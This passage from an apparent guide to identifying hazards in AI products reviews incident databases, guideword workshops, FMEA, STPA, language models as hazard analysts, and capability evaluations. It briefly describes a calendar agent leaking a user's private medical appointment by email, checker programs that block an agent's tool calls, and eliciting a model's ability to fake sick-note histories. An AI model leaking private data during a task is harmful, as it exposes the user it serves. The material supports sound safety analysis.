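The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect reports of AI systems that have caused or nearly caused harm. Because these events happened, they are harder for a sceptical manager to dismiss as far-fetched. A team can search the reports for systems similar to its own and ask whether each incident could happen with its system too.

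The records are much less useful for judging which hazards matter most because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, they are biased towards incidents that attract publicity. If the health chatbot told someone to drink bleach, screenshots would spread within hours even if nobody followed the advice. If it told a man with chest pain to lie down and he died in the night, his family might never learn that he had consulted it. The database would then include the harmless case but not the fatal one. Incident reports also don't usually show how many people used a system safely, so ten reports could mean that a product is dangerous or just that a great many people use it.

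Reports of past incidents also help only people who see how they relate to their own work. Wang and colleagues' tool showed participants working on a toxic-text classifier a report about bias in sentiment-detection software. Some immediately asked whether their classifier had the same fault, while others passed over the report. Incident databases also don't cover harms that have yet to happen.

### Workshops led by guidewords

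Engineers in older industries developed structured ways for groups to identify hazards. In a hazard identification study (HAZID), usually held early in a project, a group brainstorms hazards and records the possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards for each. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) adds a list of guidewords, such as "timing" and "amount", and the group turns each into questions beginning "what if". A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which came out of the chemical industry, is stricter. The group states what should happen at each step, then applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to look for every way the step could deviate, along with the causes and consequences.

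In one step, the invented chatbot tells a user with an emergency to call an ambulance at once. Applying three guidewords to this step might produce these entries.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The reply omits the instruction | The user writes "an elephant is sitting on my chest", which matches no phrase in the filter | The user stays at home |
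| Less | The reply only suggests seeking advice | Designers asked for a calm, reassuring tone | The user waits until morning |
| More | The instruction appears when there is no emergency | The filter reacts to "can't breathe" in a question about a blocked nose | Users learn to ignore the warning, and ambulance crews answer needless calls |

A group worried about a chatbot that warns too little would be unlikely to think unaided of the hazard in the last row, which comes from the safeguard. Suppose the filter adds its warning to 100,000 conversations a year. Only 20,000 conversations describe an emergency, so at least 80,000 of the warnings are false alarms.

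Guidewords help a team generate questions systematically, but the answers depend on whom the team invites. For example, the SWIFT guideword "timing" might prompt someone to ask what happens if a user writes at two in the morning. The team will recognize that the nurse line could be closed then only if someone present knows its hours.

HAZOP guidewords also generate many questions. Ten steps with three features each and seven guidewords produce 210 questions, which take more than ten hours at three minutes each. A HAZOP also needs a stated intention for every step. A chemical plant has one for each pipe, and a health chatbot can have one for each part of a conversation, but a general-purpose model has none for most of what people do with it. Ziosi and colleagues discuss an alternative, which is to work backwards from a harm to its causes, as in a fishbone diagram, where the causes are drawn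 as bones leading to the harm at the head. This suits very uncertain situations but works poorly for causes that reinforce one another, such as competition between developers.

### Whether support helps people find more harms

Researchers have run several experiments on helping people identify AI harms. The four described here tested lists, stories and AI assistance, but not guidewords.

Wang and colleagues built Farsight for people who create AI applications by writing prompts. It shows news reports of related incidents, along with uses, affected people and harms suggested by a language model. In a study, 42 participants first listed harms of an email summariser unaided, then practised on a different application with one of three aids, and finally listed harms of an article summariser unaided. The aids, each used by 14 people, were the full tool, a reduced version, and a document that combined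 Microsoft's guide to modelling harms with a published list of harm types. The average number of harms each person listed unaided rose by 2.42 after practice with the full tool and by 3.00 with the reduced version, but fell by 0.14 with the document.

So the aid most like an ordinary risk list did not help. Wang and colleagues suspect this was because it was tiring to work through. The evidence on quality is much weaker. Raters judged the harms no more likely or severe than before, but they barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Four of the seven raters had co-written the paper, although none of them knew which tool had produced which harm. The second summariser closely resembled the first and came soon after it, so the gain may not last or carry over to other products.

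In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) sought participants who didn't already care about responsible AI (RAI), as volunteers for such studies often do. They advertised a study of model evaluation in general, screened 291 responses and recruited 31 practitioners, who examined their own projects. A software fault made two people's data unusable, which left 29. Everyone first listed harms without reading a story. For a second task, some read plain stories of harm written by an AI model, while the others read "sticky" stories, designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one of these, maintenance software postpones repairs to the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the lift eventually traps the one employee who depends on it.

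| | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the task, without and then with stories | 7.5, then 8.3 | 5.4, then 16.6 |
| Harms listed, without and then with stories | 1.46, then 1.31 | 1.31, then 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Because the task without stories always came first, practice or fatigue could account for some of the change within each group. They less easily explain the difference between the groups, since participants were randomly assigned to one kind of story and both kinds came second. The gain is only about one harm per person, and the extra minutes include time spent reading and thinking about the stories. Two months later, nine participants answered a follow-up survey. The six who had read sticky stories mostly described specific changes, such as stricter checks on data, and the three who had read plain ones described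 little. This is encouraging, but people who had changed something were probably more likely to reply.

Vivid stories may also have drawbacks. An AI judge rated 89% of them relevant to the product, compared with 98% of the plain ones. A team that has just read about a trapped employee might also look for dramatic harms and neglect dull, common ones, a bias that incident databases share.

### What a different starting list changes

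Zhou and colleagues studied teams instead of individuals. They asked 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, to consider a companion chatbot. All 11 teams used the Futures Wheel, an exercise in which people write down a product's immediate consequences, then the consequences of those, then a third round of consequences. Five teams started from a list of risks that AI practitioners had produced in blank-page workshops, and six from an equally long list that AI models had generated. Because every team used the same exercise, the experiment compares the two starting lists, not a structured method with an unstructured one.

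A program generated the second list. It started with five roles, such as developer and regulator, and prompted a language model to list other people with a stake. The model then played each of them in turn, and each simulated person received the risks that its neighbours in a network had raised. The program ranked risks highest when they came from roles, such as parent or clinical pharmacist, that connected otherwise separate groups.

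Teams with the generated list wrote down 21.1 risks on average, against 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 in the first ring, so the whole difference came from the outer two. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the generated list helped people to think further ahead, but a difference in style between the lists may also explain the result. The generated list had plain entries such as "Users could misunderstand medication advice and take medicine incorrectly", which suggest a next step more readily than the practitioners' "Difficulties in legislating effectively".

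Both groups also seem to have followed their lists. The practitioners' list began with data breaches, and the teams that received it named slightly more privacy and security risks (1.5 against 1.0). The generated list had more technical failures, and its teams named more failures and limitations of the system (3.5 against 0). This fits the worry that a list directs attention towards its own contents, regardless of how it was written. With only 11 teams, the differences could be due to chance, and Zhou and colleagues report no test of this. Nobody rated the quality of what the teams wrote.

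The simulated stakeholders could not replace the practitioners either. Only 108 of the 244 risks that practitioners had raised matched anything in the generated lists. Raters found the best generated risks more novel than those from a single prompt, by 3.48 to 2.32 out of 5, but they scored only risks that matched one of the practitioners'. The scores therefore left out any risk that no practitioner had raised. Zhou and colleagues warn against giving the output to auditors or regulators in place of evidence from real stakeholders.

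### When AI should join the discussion

In the experiments so far, people mostly saw AI-written material before doing their own thinking. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, studied AI help during the discussion. They ran ten workshops with 54 people, some on a companion chatbot and some on a system for allocating donor kidneys. Half the teams had an AI assistant that gave hints, grouped ideas and looked up incidents.

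For the companion chatbot, the assisted teams produced 48% more "impacts", which included benefits and mitigations as well as risks. They listed 96 risks against the unassisted teams' 80, or 20% more. Raters found these risks somewhat more plausible and severe, but no more novel. For the kidney system, Govers and colleagues report 22% more impacts, although their published counts imply about 41%. The assisted teams listed 46 risks against 42, and theirs were more specific to the product but otherwise of similar quality. The assistant seems to have helped less where the subject needed expert knowledge. The evidence is weak, though, because each combination of product, brainstorming method and assistance had just one workshop, and a single talkative group could produce a difference this large.

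Participants in earlier design workshops found it intrusive when the assistant posted ideas without being asked. The final version mostly waited, and teams turned to it when they ran out of ideas or time. One participant noticed that under time pressure the group became "less critical of what the tool said". Govers and colleagues therefore advise teams to develop their own ideas first, ask AI for hints when they get stuck, and let it do more of the sorting later. They also observed that the risks people identified themselves were more often about society and the long term, while the assistant's were mainly about what the model could do, which is another reason for people to go first. The advice is sensible, but it rests on observation and comments, because the main experiment did not compare early with late help.

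People who had the assistant's help with the companion chatbot listed more risks, but they finished less anxious and were more willing to recommend the product to a friend. Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it might be one if participants had learned that the risks were manageable. In a real assessment, it could also mean that the exercise had reassured people before anyone had made the product safer.

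### Why a longer list may not be a better one

Most of these results are counts of what people wrote in a session lasting an hour or two. Suppose one team lists 21 hazards for the health chatbot, eight of which are versions of "users may trust it too much". Another team lists 15, including one that involves the nurse line. The second list is more useful but scores lower. Counting categories instead of items, as Nahar and colleagues did, removes some of the repetition but still gives a trivial category the same weight as a fatal one.

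The workshops run by Govers and colleagues suggest that the extra risks in Zhou and colleagues' Futures Wheel experiment may be less plausible. Some of the workshop teams used the same exercise on a companion chatbot, and raters scored the plausibility of the risks at 3.69 out of 5 in the first ring, 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third. Severity scores hardly changed. If the same pattern held for Zhou and colleagues, all their extra risks came from the less plausible rings. Such risks can still be worth listing, because unfamiliar harms often sound implausible at first, but the five or six extra entries per team cannot all be counted as discoveries.

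Identifying even an important hazard reduces harm only if someone acts on it and the safeguard works. None of the four experiments followed a product into use to see whether fewer people were harmed. Researchers could test hazard identification more fairly by choosing a system with a known history, giving teams only the information available before its release, and counting how many of the later serious harms they foresaw. Incident records would miss some harms, and participants might remember news about the system, but this test would still come closer to measuring whether a method finds important hazards.

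### Judging an idea before anyone builds it

The techniques so far are for products that a team has already decided to build. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) offer a method for deciding whether to build a product. They observe that many systems cause harm because the task requires better performance than a model can realistically deliver. A voicemail transcript is useful even with several mistakes, but a court transcript with the same mistakes could do serious damage.

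The method consists of seven grids, each with three levels on each axis and the riskiest squares in red. A team uses three of them to make its main judgements, comparing the performance it expects with the minimum the task requires, the expected gap between groups of users with the importance of avoiding one, and the expected frequency of errors with their severity. The other four, which help with the estimates, cover the quality of the data, important facts the model cannot observe, how many errors users expect and tolerate, and how easily anyone could detect and correct a mistake.

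The invented chatbot would be in a red square before anyone had written any code. Its operator will accept 20 mishandled emergencies out of 20,000, or one in a thousand. If the team expects one in a hundred, the error rate must be ten times lower than expected. The errors can be fatal, and a frightened user is unlikely to notice one. The team could instead build a service that helps people prepare questions for a doctor's appointment, with the emergency number fixed at the top of every page. This would still be useful with a moderately good model.

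Saxena and colleagues drew the grids from 774 cases, but only 261 of these were cases of harm, counted after the researchers merged similar incidents. The rest were 449 industry examples and 64 widely used applications. The harm cases came from incident databases and published research, so they over-represent failures that attracted attention. The researchers then tried the grids on six case studies, which illustrate how the grids work but do not show that another team would place an idea in the same square, or that ideas in red squares fail more often.

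The method also deliberately leaves out misuse, such as identity theft. It would miss the closed nurse line, where the model gives exactly the approved reply, because it looks for models that perform worse than their task requires. It works best as a cheap early filter, before a team has spent so much on a product that it no longer wants to hear that the idea is bad.

### How mature these techniques are

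Guideword workshops have the most developed procedures. IEC 31010 describes both HAZOP and SWIFT, and engineers have used HAZOP for decades. But that experience comes from industrial plants, and nobody has settled which steps, features and guidewords suit a language model. Risk lists and incident databases are public, so others can check how a team used them, but there is no accepted rule for deciding which entries apply to a given system. AI Mismatches has a clear procedure but has barely been tested. Open brainstorming is hardly repeatable, but it takes so little effort that there is seldom a good reason to leave it out.

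Little is known about how well assessors agree. Raters in the Farsight study disagreed about which harms were likely or severe, while raters for Govers and colleagues agreed fairly well by a different measure. Both groups were scoring harms that someone else had already written down, so these results don't show whether two teams using the same method would find the same hazards, which matters more for coverage.

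A team could estimate how many hazards it has missed by asking a second group to work independently and comparing the registers. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many turn up both times. If two groups find 20 hazards each and 16 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 16, or 25, and together they have found 24 of them. If only five are the same, the estimate rises to 80, and they have found 35. A small overlap is therefore strong evidence that the search is incomplete. A large overlap is only weak evidence that it is complete, because the formula assumes that the groups work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Real groups tend to notice the same obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

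## Finding hazards by analysing parts and control loops

The results of a workshop depend on what its participants happen to think of. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) reduce that dependence, because analysts first map the system and then ask the same questions about every item on the map. The map is a list of parts or steps in FMEA and a diagram of who or what controls what in STPA. Researchers have only recently tried either method on AI products.

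### FMEA and its score

An FMEA team lists the parts of a product, or the steps of a process, and writes down what each one should do and how it could fail. For each possible failure, called a *failure mode*, the team records the effect, the cause and any check that would reveal it. The team then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. Higher scores mean more serious harm, more frequent failure and a lower chance that anyone will notice in time. Multiplying the three scores gives the *risk priority number*. The team starts with the failure modes that have the highest numbers, changes the design and scores them again.

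For the invented health chatbot, two entries about the emergency filter might look like this.

| | Filter misses an emergency | Filter reacts to a blocked nose |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | A user with chest pain stays at home | Users learn to ignore the warning |
| Cause | Unusual wording | The phrase "can't breathe" in a harmless question |
| Severity | 9 | 3 |
| Occurrence | 2 | 6 |
| Detection | 5 | 5 |
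| Risk priority number | 90 | 90 |

The two failures get the same number, though the first could easily kill someone and the second is mostly a nuisance. The scores are only rankings, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the product has no clear meaning. Twenty-one combinations of scores multiply to 90, with severities ranging from 1 to 10. A small change in one score can also change the order. If one member of the team persuades the others to raise the nuisance's detection score from 5 to 6, its number becomes 108 and it ranks above the potentially fatal failure.

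The same thing happens in a worked example from Britain's workplace safety regulator. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) scores four failures of a self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory. In one, an attacker interferes with the sensors and the vehicle may fail to detect a real obstacle. This was the only failure with the maximum severity, but it had the lowest score of the four, 10 × 2 × 8 = 160. A planning failure that leads to poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys scored 7 × 4 × 6 = 168.

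A team can avoid this by sorting failures by severity first and using the other two scores only to order failures of similar severity. In 2019 the American and German car industries made a similar change in their joint FMEA handbook, replacing the product of the three scores with a table that puts severity first.

### Whether a method for broken parts suits AI

A more basic objection concerns the occurrence score. Khlaaf points out that FMEA belongs to hardware safety, where parts fail at random and engineers have measured how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a design mistake causes the same failure whenever the right conditions arise, and only changing the design removes the mistake. She argues that looking for random failures will not uncover such mistakes, and that examining parts one at a time misses failures that emerge only from the whole system. AI adds a further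 difficulty because a model's designers determine how it learns but not what it learns.

One reply is that a systematic fault can still have a frequency. Suppose the chatbot's filter misses the sentence "an elephant is sitting on my chest" every time. The fault is not random, but people who type that sentence arrive more or less at random, and the operator can count them. The count is reliable only while the users and the software stay the same, so it is little use after a model update and no use for estimating how often someone will trigger the fault deliberately.

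Chambers more practically proposes keeping the tables and changing what goes into them. He adds failure modes specific to AI, such as contaminated training data and misreading an unfamiliar scene, and new guidewords for workshops, such as "overconfidence" and "drift". He accepts part of Khlaaf's case, agreeing that AI failures can spread from one piece of software to another, so a team cannot assume that its layers of protection will fail independently, and that a single assessment before launch is not enough. But he gives no data to support his occurrence scores, so he does not answer the objection to the numbers.

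Khlaaf still recommends starting from a system-level safety engineering framework such as MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, and names STPA among the techniques needed to analyse interactions between parts. For an AI product, it is probably sensible to use FMEA as a list of questions about each step, recording the severity but putting little weight on the score from multiplying the ratings.

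### STPA in four steps

STPA looks for accidents that can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both STPA and FMEA to a text-to-image tool. To learn how people build and use such tools, they held workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight people in the industry who develop or evaluate them. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters for prompts and pictures, and a filmmaker's use of the tool to plan a video for a client.

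The analysts start by naming losses and hazards. A *loss* occurs when something a stakeholder values is damaged or disregarded, and it need not be an injury. From what the artists and developers had told them, Rismani and colleagues named losses of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. A *hazard*, in STPA, is a state of the system that would lead to a loss if circumstances were bad enough. They named three hazards for this stage, all in the training data: low-quality pairs of pictures and text, harmful content, and too little diversity.

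The second step is to draw a *control diagram*. Its boxes are controllers and the things they control, and a controller can be a person, a team or a program. Arrows pointing down show instructions, or *control actions*, and arrows pointing up show feedback. Here the controllers were a responsible AI team that decided what the training data should contain, a product team that developed the models, and the automatic filters. Drawing the diagram can itself help reveal hazards, because a missing upward arrow shows that a controller gets no feedback on whether its instructions worked.

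The third step is to ask when each control action would be unsafe. An *unsafe control action* occurs when someone fails to give a needed instruction, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. One that Rismani and colleagues identified is that the responsible AI team provides its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the necessary filters. They linked this delay to all three hazards.

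Finally, the analysts write *loss scenarios*, which describe why an unsafe control action might happen. The controller may decide badly, its feedback may be wrong or missing, the instruction may never arrive, or the recipient may fail to carry it out. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) returns to the same tool and describes a scenario in which the person responsible for safety requirements has no time to review the data before the launch date. The analysts then write a safety requirement that would prevent each scenario.

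The table shows the chain from loss to requirement for that finding and for one about the invented chatbot. The last entry for the text-to-image tool is an illustration of how an analyst might complete the chain.

| | Text-to-image tool | Invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The company's reputation | A patient's life |
| Hazard | The training data contain harmful content | A patient in an emergency cannot reach help |
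| Control action | The responsible AI team sets filtering requirements | The chatbot tells the user to phone the nurse line |
| When it is unsafe | The requirements arrive too late | The line has closed for the night |
| Loss scenario | Nobody has time to review the data before launch | The hospital changes the hours and does not tell the operator |
| Safety requirement | Filtering may not start until the product team has the requirements | The hospital must tell the operator before it changes the hours |

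The nurse line hazard appears on a control diagram as a missing arrow. The hospital controls the nurse line, the operator controls what the chatbot tells people about it, and no information passes from the hospital to the operator. Analysts could also have found the hazard with FMEA if their list of steps had included the patient's phone call and they had recorded "nobody answers" as a failure mode. A list that covered only the software would have ended with the chatbot's reply and left out the call.

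### What each method found

Rismani and colleagues carried out six analyses, one with each method for each stage.

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker's use of the tool | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries in total, and many of them concerned the same problems. In the FMEA of the training data, the researchers went through six filtering steps, such as removing sensitive records and text that is not in English, and considered whether each filter might do nothing, too little, too much or something unintended. Twelve of the 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical implications. In one, the language filter removes English words that are new or that only certain social groups use. Marginalised groups often coin such words, so artists from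 those groups might later find that the tool could not draw what they asked for. The researchers also found this hazard using STPA, and knew of no earlier public discussion of it.

STPA also identified failures between people. It revealed the problem of late filtering requirements through an arrow joining two teams in the diagram, a link that had no entry in the FMEA list. At the second stage, the diagram showed that the product team adjusted the image model without seeing the results from the filters that checked its pictures, because another team had designed the filters. Rismani and colleagues found FMEA especially thorough for the individual steps of a process and consider STPA better suited to interactions.

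These findings also partly answer Khlaaf. The filter failures are systematic faults, such as a badly chosen threshold, but a method designed for random faults still prompted the analysts to write them down. They needed the list of steps to do this, but did not need the failure rates.

The study is weaker as a comparison of the two methods. One researcher led all six analyses, with comments from three co-authors, and could use what they noticed with one method when applying the other. No one on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The artists and developers supplied information but did not take part in the analysis. The researchers describe the results as illustrations, not complete assessments, and for the training data they examined only four of the six control actions in their diagram.

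Most importantly, the study had no comparison group working without a method. A few developers with a whiteboard might have thought of the late requirements in an afternoon, particularly if they had dealt with that problem before. Rismani and colleagues compared their findings with published work to see which were new, but they note that companies rarely publish their internal failures. A hazard that is missing from the literature can therefore already be familiar to product teams.

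Evidence from other industries should help, but its value depends largely on who supplies it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites Nancy Leveson and John Thomas for the claim that STPA takes less time than older methods and reveals more causes of accidents. Leveson and Thomas created STPA and wrote its handbook, so they know the method very well but are not independent judges of it.

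### Google's experience with ordinary software

Google has used STPA since 2020 to prevent failures in its services, most of which are conventional software. Two of its engineering leaders describe the work in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article that USENIX, an association for computing professionals, published. ("SRE" stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running.)

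Their main example is a program that saves computing resources by reducing the quota of any service that regularly uses less than its quota. This reduction is the control action, and it is unsafe if it leaves a service with less than it needs. The safety requirement is therefore that the program must never reduce a quota below the service's current needs. Engineers had looked closely at how the program calculated new quotas, but much less closely at the usage figures it received.

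In 2021 the figures the program received for a critical service were far too low, so it scheduled a large cut. It waited several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody had set it up to notify anyone. The cut went ahead and caused a significant outage. Like the chatbot's nurse line, the delay was useless because the people who could have acted were not told.

That account explains a failure that had already happened, and causes are easier to see in hindsight. A second example is more persuasive because the engineers found the flaw in advance. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a planned system for showing road closures on Google Maps. An outside supplier would periodically send a complete list of closures, and the system would compare each list with the previous one and pass on only the differences.

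Suppose that 25th Street appears on the second list, but the instruction to close it never takes effect on the map. The third list also contains 25th Street. The system compares the two lists, finds no difference and does nothing, so the map shows an open road for as long as the closure lasts, even though no component has failed. The designers had assumed that the previous list always matched the map. The control diagram exposed this assumption by prompting the question of how the system would detect a mismatch.

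The analysis took 26 hours of engineers' time, and Klein and colleagues estimate that repairing the flaw after launch would have taken months. The USENIX article reports that analyses of some of Google's most complex systems found hundreds of loss scenarios, with a few engineer-weeks of work per analysis. These are good signs, but they do not show that the analyses prevented outages. Nobody had to make the later repair, so the estimate of months is untested. Neither account compares the method with an ordinary design review, and nor does the Google pilot that Mylius cites. Google's engineers were also trying to persuade others to adopt the method.

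The results may not carry over fully to AI products either. Whether a road is open or a service has enough computing power is a matter of fact, but whether the health chatbot has reassured a frightened user too much is a matter of judgement. Analysts therefore have to decide what counts as unsafe before they can look for unsafe control actions.

### Adapting STPA to AI products

Most guidance on STPA deals with systems such as power stations and aircraft. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon therefore wrote a version for AI, called PHASE (process-oriented hazard analysis for AI systems), for people with no training in system safety. They developed it by applying STPA to three products. One was a Dutch system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies, and another was a Canadian system, still in development, that learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes.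 The third was the text-to-image tool again. They chose three parts of each product and drew nine control diagrams in all.

PHASE changes the four steps little. Its main addition is at the start, where it directs analysts to published lists of AI harms, regulations and the people affected, so that they consider more than injury and damage. For the sepsis system, the possible losses included a baby's life, doctors' time and reputation, and the privacy of patients' records.

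The sepsis diagrams show why it matters to include people. An alert that doctors are free to ignore is feedback that helps them decide. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the program is controlling the doctors, and the diagram has to place it above them. A false alarm is then more dangerous because nobody may overrule it, even though the software and its accuracy are the same.

Another finding was that the team preparing the training data could include measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The system is meant to warn before a doctor suspects anything, so this mistake could make it look accurate in testing but leave it of little use on the ward.

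Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can trace who chose a model's data and design but cannot draw a useful control diagram of what the model has learned. They also say that arrows for control and feedback represent joint decisions and informal influence poorly. The evidence that beginners can use the guide is thin. Only four graduate students tried a draft, and their comments led to clearer wording. That trial checked whether people understand the instructions, but not whether they find the important hazards.

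STPA seems well suited to AI agents that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email and calendars, because each tool call is a control action. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that resolves calendar clashes. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The assistant moves the meeting and sends the colleague an email that reveals the appointment, even though the calendar and the email program both work properly.

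Doshi and colleagues anticipate such a leak by listing what each person values and defining the corresponding losses. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. The other people at the meeting value prompt notice, so another is a late update. Emails about a change must therefore leave out private information unless the user has authorised it, and everyone attending must be told promptly of every change. An assistant could meet the privacy requirement alone by never sending an email, which is a good reason to consider more than one stakeholder.

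Doshi and colleagues then go beyond ordinary STPA by translating the requirements into rules that a separate program would check before each tool call, so that safety does not depend on the language model following its instructions. The program would block any email containing data the recipient should not see, require one email to each attendee after every change, let routine messages through, and ask the user about doubtful cases.

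Doshi and colleagues have tested this only on a formal model of the system, using software that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software quickly found a leak without the rules but none once they were added, and the assistant could still reschedule a meeting and tell people about it. But the guarantee covers only the requirements somebody thought to write, and it relies on correct labels, so if a tool labels a private note as public, the rule will let it through. They also restrict the approach to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an assistant that can do almost anything.

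### Language models as hazard analysts

The paperwork for STPA grows quickly with the size of the diagram. In an example from Raeisdanaei and colleagues, a small system has 20 control actions, each with four unsafe versions, and each of those 80 unsafe versions has four loss scenarios, for a total of 320 scenarios. Much of this work is repetitive, which makes it an obvious job for a language model.

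To test the idea, they gave GPT-4o the control diagram from the handbook's example of an aircraft braking system, with a list of losses and hazards. GPT-4o produced 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five wrong. They judged 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful.

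The second result is hard to accept as reported, because the list of hazards included some that the handbook uses for entirely different systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those. In one, a communication error prevents a satellite from collecting scientific data, which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. The reviewers still marked all 22 as correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by arguing that a loss scenario may link directly to a hazard without involving a control action. The method does allow this, but the 22 scenarios would not help an engineer make the brakes safe.

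The handbook is also public, so GPT-4o's training data may have included the example. Two earlier studies that Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite found that at most about half of a model's output was correct. All these figures measure only whether what the model wrote was correct, so a model could score well and still omit an important entry.

How much a draft covers depends heavily on which model writes it. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, asked five models to analyse a car's emergency braking, a drug infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. Nobody checked how many of the extra entries were useful, but a team that used only the model with the shortest lists would have had no sign that anything was missing.

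Tetteh and colleagues built several checks into their tool. An ordinary program creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. Other checks flag requirements that use vague words such as "adequate", flag claims that an analysis is "certification-ready", and compare any safety standard the model cites with a reference list.

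The tool can also have a second model analyse the same system and show where the two models disagree. An early version compared the labels on the entries and reported total disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controllers. The researchers changed it to compare the wording of the entries instead. The tool logs every request and response. If errors remain, it will not produce a report for distribution unless an engineer records a reason for overriding it.

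Detailed instructions also help. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a standard or sounding too certain, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Without special instructions, the average was 1.03. Twenty-one specific rules for hazard analysis raised it to 1.85, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05.

The blank entries ensure that the model covers everything on the control diagram, but in this tool the model also draws the diagram. If it leaves out the hospital, the program creates no entry for the nurse line's opening hours, and the draft still passes every completeness check. Newer models will write better drafts than those tested, but no model can account for an arrangement that nobody has described to it. It is therefore safer to divide the work as Raeisdanaei and colleagues propose. People define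 the losses and hazards and draw the diagram, the model drafts the long lists that follow, and an engineer removes the mistakes and adds what is missing.

### Cost and maturity

Both methods take less time than their reputations suggest, at least for a small system. Each of the six analyses of the text-to-image tool took 10 to 12 hours, for a total of 60 to 72 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews. The road-closure analysis at Google took 26 hours.

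The skill needed for this kind of analysis is harder to come by than the time. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that two days were not enough to teach people to draw a useful control diagram, mainly because they struggled to choose the right level of detail. A typical diagram of a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, and reducing millions of lines of code to that many takes practice. Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. Only about half of those who registered attended, and most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems. A smaller company with no experts to help could expect at least as much difficulty.

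FMEA is easier to do because the staff who run a process already know its steps, whereas STPA needs someone who can see how the teams and components fit together. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues suggest starting STPA earlier, because changing who controls what is harder than changing a single step. The chatbot's team could draw its control diagram while the product was still a proposal, and save FMEA for the steps where a mistake could kill someone, such as the emergency filter.

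Both methods have written procedures that other people can follow. FMEA also has decades of industrial use and established scoring scales, though Rismani and colleagues had to borrow their scales from the car industry. Neither method has an accepted standard for use on AI. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon want a standard for PHASE, partly because a company could use a poor analysis to give outsiders false assurance.

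Much less is known about whether different analysts would reach the same results. None of these studies asked two teams of people to analyse the same AI product independently, and the large differences between language models give reason for doubt. Checks against outcomes are even rarer. Google reports that its engineers fixed flaws before they caused trouble, but these were in conventional software. The studies of AI products ended with a list of hazards or a set of rules, and none followed a product into use to see which harms the analysts had missed.

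## Testing what a model can do and tends to do

A hazard analysis of the hypothetical chatbot can identify a failure such as "chest pain answered as indigestion", but someone has to run the chatbot to find out whether it makes that mistake once in a hundred emergencies or once in a million. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do at its best, while a *propensity test* measures how it tends to behave in ordinary conditions. The results can differ, since a chatbot that can recognise a heart attack may still tell an apologetic user to lie down and rest. Red teams, which deliberately attack the system, may find faults in either its capabilities or its tendencies.

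### A capability evaluation, step by step

One misuse on the chatbot team's list was inventing a convincing illness for a sick note, a small but complete example of a dangerous capability.

The testers start by naming the harm: employers pay for sick leave that nobody needed, and doctors lose time. Then they name the ability the harm depends on, which is writing a medical history consistent enough to hold up under a doctor's questions, since anyone can invent a headache unaided. Testers could easily make the mistake of using a quiz on general medical knowledge instead, because it would be simpler to run and would look relevant.

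Next, the testers choose the tasks. They might ask for 100 false histories, covering different illnesses and jobs, and mix them with 100 real ones. They also have to bring out the model's full ability, which researchers call *elicitation*. The released chatbot would probably refuse to write a false history, which would hide whatever ability the model has. So the testers use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, word the request in several ways, and supply the reference books that a determined user would have. To score the results, doctors who don't know which histories are false read all 200 and mark the ones they would accept.

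The testers' last step is to state what they can conclude from the result. If the doctors accept 60 of the false histories, the model has the ability. If they accept none, the testers know only that the model failed at these tasks with this much help, and a better prompt or a new tool might have changed the result.

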